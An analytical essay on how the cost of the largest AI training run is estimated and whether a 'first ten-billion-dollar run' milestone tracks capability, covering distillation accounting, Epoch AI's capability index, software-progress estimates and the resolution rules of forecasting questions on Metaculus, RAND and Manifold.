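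A bigger budget in 2026 does not always mean more computation. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), citing the amended prospectus, reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter at much higher prices than in its long contracts. Chip rents had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. At rental prices, a run that would have cost $800 million before that increase would cost about $1.04 billion after it, passing the $1 billion milestone with no extra computation.

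xAI's chips show how little a fleet's size reveals about the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that the company, now part of SpaceX, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which is about 100,000 chips for 100 days. With its whole fleet, xAI could therefore have trained six models of that size at once, or one model six times as large. It has since rented one of its two main sites to Anthropic, so part of what looks from outside like xAI's training capacity now belongs to a competitor's budget.

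### Whose cost a teacher model is

Distillation makes it hard to say what even a single released model cost. Epoch AI asks, but does not answer, whether a small model's total should include the cost of training a large model that wrote its training data.

The cost of a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 depends heavily on whether it includes the cost of training R1. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distil it. R1 has about 37 billion active weights, so generating those tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Even at 3% of peak speed, that is less than 3,000 hours on an H800, or under $6,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at a typical pretraining utilisation.

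DeepSeek's small models performed well for so little extra spending. The largest version Epoch lists, built on a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series, scored 72.6% on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%, so distillation works less well for smaller models. The 32-billion version depended on Alibaba's pretraining, which DeepSeek did not pay for.

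An analyst could count the cost of a released model in several ways, each giving a different number. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on a large teacher model that it never releases and $50 million generating training data with it. The developer then trains four small models on that data for $150 million each and releases them.

| Rule for the teacher's cost | Cost of each small model | Sum over the four |
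|---|---|---|
| Leave out the teacher and its data | $150 million | $0.6 billion |
| Share the teacher and its data equally | $362.5 million | $1.45 billion |
| Charge both in full to every model | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Dividing a teacher model's cost equally among the models distilled from it is the only method that adds up to what the developer spent. But each model's estimated cost then falls whenever the developer distils another from the same teacher. Counting the teacher's full cost towards every small model puts the cost of each at a billion dollars, which is what a newcomer would have to spend to make one from scratch.

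When a small model is trained on data generated by a teacher model, counting its cumulative compute does not automatically include the teacher's training, because the small model has none of the teacher's weights. Forecasters have to decide separately whether to count the teacher's compute.

In the same example, the developer's most expensive run produced a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. That run does not count as a final training run, so Epoch AI's method would put its $800 million under experiments and other research. Epoch's finding that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending therefore does not show that GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI trained in 2024. The other $4.5 billion could have included a larger run that OpenAI did not disclose, although the size of its clusters would have made such a run hard to hide.

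The teacher model can also belong to another company. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for training. Epoch AI thinks these may have amounted to about 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what distilling R1 takes. Epoch guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but warns that the evidence is patchy and that the gains may be concentrated on particular benchmarks. If MiniMax saved that much, Anthropic in effect paid part of the cost of MiniMax's models. It would be unreasonable to add the cost of training Claude to MiniMax's spending, but a forecaster who leaves it out will underestimate the cost of making models of that quality.

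### One budget, many largest runs

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on development compute in a year, slightly more than OpenAI did in 2025. The cost of its largest run depends on how it divides the money.

| Division of $10 billion | All final runs | Largest final run |
|---|---|---|
| Same shares as OpenAI in 2024 | $0.96 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Same shares as MiniMax, with Hailuo 02 as the largest | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
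| Same total share as Z.ai, split evenly over six models | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| A $1.5 billion unreleased teacher and one small released model | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Half of the money on one model | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The largest final run costs between $0.2 billion and $5 billion, a 25-fold range, even though the developer has the same budget in every row. The last division is unlikely, since a company that skipped most of its experiments would be risking $5 billion on an untested design. But the first three rows use shares that Epoch AI estimated for real companies, and they include final runs that cost less than $1 billion and others that cost more.

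A developer that puts 8% of its development compute into its largest run would have to spend about $125 billion a year on development for that run to reach the next milestone, $10 billion. At MiniMax's 13% it would need about $78 billion, and at 50% it would need $20 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 also covers serving customers. If half goes to development, a $10 billion run would take 40% of that half, five times GPT-4.5's share.

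### Whether the share could rise again

The strongest reason to expect these shares to change is that experiments may get cheaper. Developers already use their own models in research. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve AI systems, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If software agents can find the right design with half as many trial runs, a developer could spend the savings on the final run.

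A developer that spends $90 on experiments for every $10 on final runs, and then needs only half as many experiments, frees $45. If it moved all of that into final runs, their share would rise from 10% to 55%. It could also spend the $45 on more experiments, in which case the share would not change at all. The choice depends on how experiments and final runs combine to make a better model. In the simplest case, quality grows with both:

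> quality is proportional to (number of experiments)^a × (compute in the final run)^b

The developer then does best by spending a share b ÷ (a + b) of its money on the final run. This share does not depend on the price of an experiment, so if experiments get cheaper, the developer runs more of them and spends the same share on the final run. That share would rise only if extra experiments lost value faster than the formula implies, for example because researchers ran out of ideas worth testing.

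Researchers have to test whether a method works at large scale, so a larger final run needs larger tests beforehand. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why experiments take most of the compute. But automating research can raise development spending without adding anything to the final run, because the agents also use chips. Anthropic's own use of Claude is already part of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the speed-up from using AI in research was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

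Final runs' share of spending could also rise because the growth of RL makes them more expensive. Epoch AI also points out that companies kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly, so they now have far more chips relative to the size of a run and could increase the size of their runs quickly.

The evidence so far does not show the share rising. GPT-5 probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's budget than GPT-4.5 did, and Astra's estimated share of the 2026 budget is at most about the same as GPT-4.5's share in 2024. But the figures for 2025 and 2026 rest on guesses about how OpenAI divides its compute, so a share of 15% would be hard to rule out for either year.

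If developers spent a larger share of their budgets on their largest runs, the ten-billion-dollar milestone would be harder to interpret. Suppose a developer with a constant budget of $25 billion raised the share spent on its largest run from 8% to 25%. The cost of that run would go from $2 billion to about $6 billion, an increase that would take about sixteen months at the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, but the developer would have bought no more computation than before.

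## How well the cost of the largest run tracks capability

To predict capability from "the first ten-billion-dollar run", a forecaster has to assume that a more expensive run produces a better model. This assumption is safe when a developer changes only the amount of compute. Over the past three years, however, developers have also changed their methods, their data and how long their models reason before answering, and the size of the run has been a poor guide to which model was best.

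### What compute buys when the method stays the same

No single test can compare models released years apart, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI therefore combines the scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests:

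> score = σ(slope of the test × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so any link between capability and compute comes from the scores.

Ho and colleagues then related capability to compute:

> capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

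The number k measures how much extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Companies usually increase compute and improve algorithms and data at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's models, assuming that the models in each family differ mainly in size. They got 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, an average of about 0.17.

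On average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The best available models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold larger run added as much capability as about eight months of progress. On the published index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, one unit is about 24 points, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to doubling the length of task a model could complete.

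Meta's Llama 3 models allow a similar check. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, treats eight of them, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, as a natural experiment. Meta released all eight within eight months of 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. tmychow fitted a line to their test scores against pretraining compute and extended it to GPT-4.5, which tmychow estimates used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line.

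Ho and colleagues score GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09, a gain of 0.49. Ten times the compute should add 0.28 to 0.46, depending on the model family. But OpenAI also had two years to improve its algorithms and data, and the researchers estimate that such improvements add about 0.3 a year to the best models at fixed compute, so the expected gain was closer to 1.0. Much of the shortfall is probably because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length.

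The slope may be unreliable. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which is much lower than the other two for no reason they could find, and a shallow line is easier for GPT-4.5 to exceed. The evidence also comes mainly from models whose developers publish their compute. A contributor to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* pointed out that such data are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones.

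The index has limits too, since developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### The larger runs of 2026

After OpenAI and others had concentrated on post-training for a time, developers began releasing large new base models again in 2026. Three of these models are relevant to whether greater size still improves capability, though none of their developers has published a FLOP count.

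OpenAI released Spud in April as GPT-5.5. Brockman called it "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI trained it in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to the company's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI had gone more than a year without releasing a model on newly pretrained weights.

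None of this shows how large the run was. Outsiders often infer a model's size from its price and speed, but OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 responds as quickly as GPT-5.4. Either GPT-5.5 is not much bigger or better chips make up for its size. NVIDIA has said that a 100,000-GPU cluster it set up with OpenAI completed several large training runs, but has not said which models they produced.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the same month. It wrote in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to withhold the model from general release. It instead gave a small group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Forecasting AI Futures' essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimate of the compute used to train Mythos. It quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10^27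 FLOP, which he based on Anthropic's total compute supply, not on anything known about the run. The essay notes that this is roughly what the industry's long-term trend would predict. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series.

If Greenblatt is right, the run may have cost less than a billion dollars. At the price per FLOP assumed earlier for Astra, 10^27 FLOP would cost $0.35 billion to $0.7 billion, though heavy use of RL would raise the cost. Anthropic may therefore have built a model it considered too capable for general release without reaching the first milestone.

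Anthropic's next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, is some evidence that size caused the jump. A statement quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that the model "lands on the pre-Mythos Preview trend". If better methods alone had caused the jump, Anthropic could have used them on the smaller Opus as well, and Opus 4.7 should have risen above the trend. The reader also suggested that Anthropic may have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos, in which case the large run would have helped the smaller model, but only enough to keep it on the trend.

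GPT-6 Astra is the best documented of the three because OpenAI called it the company's largest run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives it an ECI of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering tests, Astra's 164 trails Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's four-point lead over Sol equals about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. With all else equal, a developer would need two to three times the compute to gain those four points.

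The size of the improvement varies across other tests. In a table published by OpenAI, Astra scores 61.2 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. Astra also scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where Sol scores 83.0%, and 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, where Sol scores 22.4%. A test cannot measure further improvement once a model gets nearly everything right, so the ECI may understate Astra's gain.

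*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a larger surprise on tasks that Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers estimate that Astra can do such tasks when they take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Their earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A model that cannot write out its reasoning has to rely on what training put into its weights, so the result fits the idea that a bigger run gave Astra a stronger base. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and their estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on their tasks.

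### When the largest model was not the best

In 2025, smaller models often beat larger ones. According to tmychow, OpenAI's presentation at the GPT-4.5 launch showed the model doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much to use. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI also thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

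Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was another large model without a clear lead over its rivals. Grok 4 did better, but not by as much as its size would suggest. Ho and colleagues give it a capability of 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. GPT-5 reached 2.65 a month after Grok 4, though Epoch AI thinks its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used for the largest models grew fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. A forecaster who followed the largest runs would have been tracking different models from the ones that led the field.

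Epoch AI lists o3 among the models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, and its capability score is 0.91 units above GPT-4's. Tripling the compute adds about 0.18 units at the average slope and 0.22 at the steepest, so larger training runs account for no more than about a quarter of the gain. The rest must have come from better algorithms, better data, more effective post-training and longer answers.

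Progress also sped up while the compute of the leading models was growing slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and loosely links the change to reasoning models and the growing use of RL. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

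The April date is uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time. The estimated change also came five months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be the whole cause. Still, a forecaster looking at the modest size of the leading models' training runs would have expected progress to slow down, and nobody claims that it did.

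These results don't contradict the Llama comparisons. More compute improves a model if the method stays the same, but a better method can improve it more. The cost of the largest run therefore predicts capability well only if the same developer has both the most compute and the best methods.

### What a billion dollars buys two years apart

Even if every developer used equally good methods, the same sum would buy a better model each year, partly because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year as it did the year before. At that rate, if a billion dollars buys 2 × 10^27 FLOP today, it will buy about 3.6 × 10^27 in two years. The trend is not reliable over short periods, and chip rents rose during 2026.

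Software is the larger reason and is much harder to measure. Researchers usually express software progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount falls threefold, a run can reach an ability that previously took three times the compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, calls compute adjusted for this progress "effective compute" and describes it as one of the best available predictors of progress. A dollar figure can stand in for effective compute only if the forecaster knows how fast chips and software are improving.

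Estimates of software progress vary enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and the size of the model stay the same.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of between roughly 3-fold and 4-fold, including one of 4-fold from Amodei. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models, not of training them.
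- Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of 6-fold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey that Ho wrote in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at about 60-fold for developers reaching a level of ability that others have already reached.

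Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out better data by design, while Ho thinks better data may account for most of the progress. A developer that is catching up can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which the first developer to reach that level could not do. Ho's survey cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

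Software gains can also depend on the size of the run. The survey describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of network called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If modern improvements behave the same way, developers get their full benefit only by training larger models, which would make spending on large runs more important than the other estimates suggest. However, these experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, about a billionth of the rough estimate for Astra.

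The table applies four of the estimates and the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips to a billion-dollar run. It converts effective compute into ECI points using the average slope from the Llama families.

| Yearly software progress | Effective compute for $1 billion after two years | Gain in ECI | Cost of matching the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4.7 times as much | 6 points | $210 million |
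| 3-fold (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) | 16 times as much | 11 points | $61 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 66 times as much | 17 points | $15 million |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 180 times as much | 21 points | $5 million |

A billion-dollar model could be 6 to 21 points better than one that cost the same two years earlier. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points, so a forecaster who predicts the cost correctly but is off by two years on the date could misjudge capability by as much as that gap.

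At 14 points a year, the best score rises 28 points in two years, more than the gain from a fixed budget in any row of the table. Larger budgets and longer reasoning presumably account for the difference, but the yearly rate is uncertain enough to change the comparison.

Longer reasoning also weakens the link between training cost and capability, because a model's score then depends partly on how much compute the user buys. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five settings that control how much it reasons before answering. The model scored 43 at the lowest setting, 52 at the next and 57 at the highest, all with the same training cost. A forecast of what a billion-dollar model can do therefore has to specify how much reasoning the model is allowed.

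### The case for keeping the milestone

The cost of the largest run is still worth tracking even if it doesn't correspond to a level of capability. It can show who is able to compete, how much a company will risk on one attempt, and whether developers still expect larger runs to be worthwhile.

A company that cannot pay for a frontier run cannot be the first to build a frontier model, even if it can later copy one for less. But analysts can see who has the hardware without estimating the cost of any run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year and chips have improved 1.35-fold a year, so the hardware behind those runs has grown about 3.2-fold a year. These rates are close enough that analysts can use site capacity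 instead of run cost to judge who can compete.

Site capacity also allows comparisons between countries, even when training costs are unknown. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which it ranks as the world's largest. Huawei would therefore struggle to match a training run that used all of Colossus 2.

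A company may be able to pay for an expensive run and still be unable to compete. xAI carried out the most expensive run in Epoch AI's table and later rented one of its two main sites to Anthropic. The milestone is also a poor guide to what followers can do, since by the estimates above they could match a billion-dollar model two years later for between $5 million and $210 million.

Developers know far more than outsiders about whether a larger run will work. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said of the experiments that precede a large run, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". When a company commits a large block of chips to one run for months, outsiders can infer that its private results were encouraging. This is probably the most useful thing they can learn from a very large run. They could not learn it from chip purchases alone, because a company can use the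 same chips to serve customers.

However, a run's dollar cost is a poor measure of how much the company is risking on it. GPT-4.5 used about 8% of OpenAI's development compute in 2024, but the same spending would be under 2% of a $25 billion development budget in 2026. A better measure is the share of the company's chips that the run occupies, and for how long. A delay also hurts a company, because companies in this industry count their leads in weeks. According to press reports collected in *GPT 6*, OpenAI's leaders would not estimate in August 2026 how far new safeguards would push back Astra's launch.

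A company's confidence can also be misplaced. OpenAI bet on GPT-4.5 and abandoned it within weeks of its release.

If the leading developers stopped training larger models, that would be important evidence that they no longer thought larger models were worth training. In 2025, tmychow argued that developers would return to larger pretraining runs because long reasoning makes a model expensive to serve, and a bigger model needs fewer words to reach the same answer. The larger runs of 2026 support that prediction.

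Even a simple forecast about the size of training runs is hard to settle. You's forecast was for no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. If Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is right, Anthropic reached that size about a year early, and the rough figure for Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is 1.4 × 10^27. But both figures may include RL, and the forecast covered only pretraining. If the Astra figure is right, the model used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-4 did three and a half years earlier. That is slower growth than the old pattern of a hundredfold jump with every generation, but not far from the hundredfold every three years that You considered feasible.

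The cost of the largest run was a misleading signal of progress from 2023 to 2025. Training compute for the leading models grew slowly in those years, yet progress accelerated in 2024. Larger runs have since returned without visibly changing the pace. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, close to the earlier rate of 14 points a year. Developers may have needed the larger runs to keep up that pace as the easy gains from RL ran out, or they may have kept it up mostly by other means. To find out which, outsiders would need to know how many FLOP each model used for pretraining and for RL, and they couldn't work that out from a dollar cost.

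## How forecasting questions about the largest run are worded and settled

Forecasting sites have turned the milestone into questions whose answers can later be scored. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules an administrator uses to settle it. How useful the milestone still is as a test of forecasters depends on these rules, because two people who agree about what a developer will do can still give different answers if they disagree about what counts as a run or as its cost.

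### A scale that stops at a billion dollars

The question closest to the milestone is on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its members and publishes a combined one. In *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, will_aldred and Lawrence asked for the cost in millions of dollars for 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2030. The table shows the forecasts from late December 2024, when 25 people had taken part.

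| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 million | $128 million | $214 million | $178 million |
| 2024 | $219 million | $368 million | $544 million | Open |
| 2026 | $617 million | $873 million | $1 billion (top of the scale) | Open |
| 2030 | $889 million | $1 billion (top of the scale) | $1 billion (top of the scale) | Open |

The scale ends at a billion dollars, and any higher cost falls into one group labelled "more than 1k". Forecasters who expected a $1.1 billion run in 2030 would have entered nearly the same forecast as those who expected a $20 billion run. The quartiles still give a rough probability that the largest run would cost over a billion dollars. Forecasters put it between a quarter and a half for 2026, and between a half and three-quarters for 2030. They had no way to give a forecast for the ten-billion-dollar milestone.

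The Metaculus question's official answer for 2023, $178 million, is hard to match with later estimates. Epoch AI now puts the most expensive run of that year, GPT-4, at $40 million on its amortised basis. At cloud prices the run would be about $80 million, less than half the official answer. The answer may come from an early estimate like the widely quoted one of about $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. Epoch's table now puts Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The question's title gives a currency but no price basis, and forecasters who had correctly predicted Epoch's current figure would have scored badly.

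The cost of the largest run in 2024 depends on whether the cost is amortised or based on rental prices, and on whether a run is counted in the year it was trained or the year the model was released. The most expensive model released in 2024 in Epoch's table is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at an amortised cost of $50 million. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, at a rental cost of about $390 million, and released it the following year. The median forecast of $368 million is close if GPT-4.5 counts at its rental cost, but about seven times too high if only 2024 releases count at their amortised cost.

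### The largest "experiment"

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts made predictions over four months. Question 46 asked how much would be spent on compute in "the largest AI experiment" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Hadshar, who analysed the answers with the institute, the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts.

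By the end of 2024, the highest amortised cost in Epoch AI's table was $50 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which lies between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. If GPT-4.5's rental cost is the right comparison, the experts were too low by a factor of 6.5 and the superforecasters by a factor of 11. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. To say which group did better on question 46, someone would first have to choose a price basis, such as amortised or rental cost.

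The forecasts of growth are easier to judge. Hadshar calculated that the forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied yearly growth in spending of 6.4 to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5% for experts. Spending takes 22 years to grow tenfold at 11% a year, but about two and a half years at the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2016. Some teams had reasoned that costs were stuck at around $10 million, and others that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the demand for larger models. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

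Some of the forecasters also doubted that the question would stay meaningful. One, writing about 2050, was "not sure it will be coherent to talk about a single AI experiment", because developers would probably improve long-lived models in steps. Another team thought that total spending might rise a good deal while each experiment stayed small, with developers combining the parts into a more powerful system. They also suggested that developers might add to an existing model every year. Companies were doing this with commercial models by 2026, much sooner than the forecaster writing about 2050 had expected.

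The word "experiment" also appears in Metaculus' question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021). A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Metaculus stopped accepting forecasts on the question in March 2025 and scheduled its resolution for the end of 2030. Measuring operations instead of dollars avoids the price problem but leaves open whether an experiment is one run or a whole project.

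### Questions about FLOP

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has the most careful rules of any of these questions. It covers models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP and published before 1 June 2027, and forecasters give separate probabilities for American and other developers. The administrators settle it using the developer's own statement of its training compute or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch has stopped publishing estimates, they consult experts or other research organisations.

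If a model comes out with no information about its compute, the administrators wait for Epoch's estimate and then settle the question as of the model's release date. They do not score forecasts made after that date, so people can't earn points for predicting something that has already happened. If a model had come out on 3 September 2026 and Epoch had estimated it at more than 10^27 FLOP the following March, the six months of forecasts in between would not count. The administrators will void the question if a model published before the question opened turns out to have passed the threshold.

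The fallback applies if Epoch stops making estimates, but not if Epoch continues to estimate other models and has too little information about the largest one. GPT-6 Astra may be such a case. A rough calculation from its chip count gives 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, above the threshold, but that figure comes from neither OpenAI nor Epoch. The administrators could keep waiting past the deadline, since no rule sets when they must stop.

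RAND's rules also ignore Epoch's confidence grades. An estimate of 10^27 FLOP with the lowest grade, "speculative", covers anything from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28. The bottom of that range is little more than GPT-4 used. Accepting weak estimates lets the administrators settle the question sooner, but they may settle it wrongly.

In two other questions, forecasters predict the estimate itself. One is Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), which allowed fifteen months between the last forecast and the final resolution. Its scale had the same fault as the cost question's. For at least one year the scale stopped at 10^26 FLOP, and a copy from January 2025 shows 8.5% of the probability above that point. The next month xAI released Grok-3, whose training run passed 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The other question is on Manifold, where people bet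 with play money. One option in a market about 2026 pays out if Epoch estimates that a run has used more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP, with no separate test of whether such a run took place. This wording makes clear that bettors are partly predicting Epoch's behaviour.

Relying on an official body to settle a question can also fail. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would recognise a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The 32 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump took office that day and revoked the executive order that had required developers to report runs of that size. Grok-3 came out a month later, so the forecasters were probably right that a model of that size would be trained, but their forecasts were not scored.

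### What counts as a run on Manifold

Manifold's markets come closest to the wording of the milestone because their creators put billion-dollar thresholds in the titles. Bettors on *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024* gave zero runs a 73% chance in late December 2024, up from 60% that September. The creator counted runs that cost at least a billion nominal dollars, finished in 2024 and incurred most of their cost that year. Spending on hardware, electricity, staff, data and fine-tuning counted if it was new and went toward a new model, but testing and legal fees did not.

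The timing rule leaves out some runs entirely. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on a run between July and December 2024 and another $400 million before finishing in March 2025. The run does not count for 2024 because it ended in 2025, and it would not count in a 2025 market with the same rules because most of the spending came in 2024.

The rule about hardware is a larger problem. GPT-4.5 probably fell well short of a billion dollars if the rule counts only the value that chips lose during a run, but it may have qualified if the rule counts the full price of a cluster bought for a new model. Even the 40,000 chips at the bottom of Epoch AI's range would cost about $1.3 billion at the $32,000 per chip that OpenAI's GPT-4 hardware cost. Bettors discussing the market also disagreed about GPT-4's cost. One gave $60 million, and another recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,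 had said over $100 million without explaining what he included.

Another participant asked what would happen if OpenAI spent a billion dollars on an attempt at GPT-5, failed, fixed the errors and started again. The creator had expected "many edge-cases" but had no rule for this one. The attempts could count as two billion-dollar runs that yielded one product, or as a single two-billion-dollar run, half of which contributed only experience to the released model.

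Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced* has a deadline of 31 December 2026 and requires a compute cost above a billion dollars for a single model's training run, not a research programme. Its creator accepts a developer's disclosure, a credible academic estimate, or a calculation by Epoch AI from a disclosed FLOP count and market rental prices. The listing showed a 55% chance but had no traders, so the figure is almost no evidence of what informed people expected.

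The creator also accepts published estimates "at face value" if the source is credible. An estimate based on the purchase price of a cluster could therefore settle the market differently from one based on amortised cost, and the first to be published would decide the outcome. Epoch's usual figures wouldn't fit the wording, since they are amortised and in 2023 dollars. Epoch's table contains no run above $500 million, and OpenAI has not published a FLOP count for Astra. The market will probably settle as "no", even though the highest of the earlier rental estimates for Astra is nearly $2 billion.

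The phrase "single discrete training run" comes from a Manifold market on a different subject, *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*. That market is about whether a company will say that an AI agent started and managed a run without a person approving each step. An automated system wrote the question from a research paper. The threshold is more than $1 million in the title but more than $10 million in the criteria. The market had two traders and a probability of 31%.

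One Manifold question has the clearest price rule on the site. It defines cost as the market rental price of the computing hardware, excluding staff, buildings and data. Its definition of a training run is less useful. It describes a run as "a discrete process" of adjusting a model's parameters on a dataset, which assumes the process has a clear start and end. This definition also fits reinforcement learning (RL) awkwardly, because in RL the model generates much of its own data during training.

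Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* shows how hard it is to separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Traders bet on whether a leading model would use more FLOP in fine-tuning than in pretraining before 2026. The creator counted all RL, and training on synthetic data, as fine-tuning, and planned to call the question ambiguous if developers began doing RL during the initial training phase. If the outcome was unclear, the creator would wait a year and then settle the market as "not applicable".

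After a Grok release, one bettor found no published count of FLOP or tokens and conceded on the basis of a rough calculation. That may have been premature, because if Grok 4's GPU-hours were split evenly between pretraining and RL, RL would account for only 12 to 30% of the FLOP. The probability in one copy of the market was 42%.

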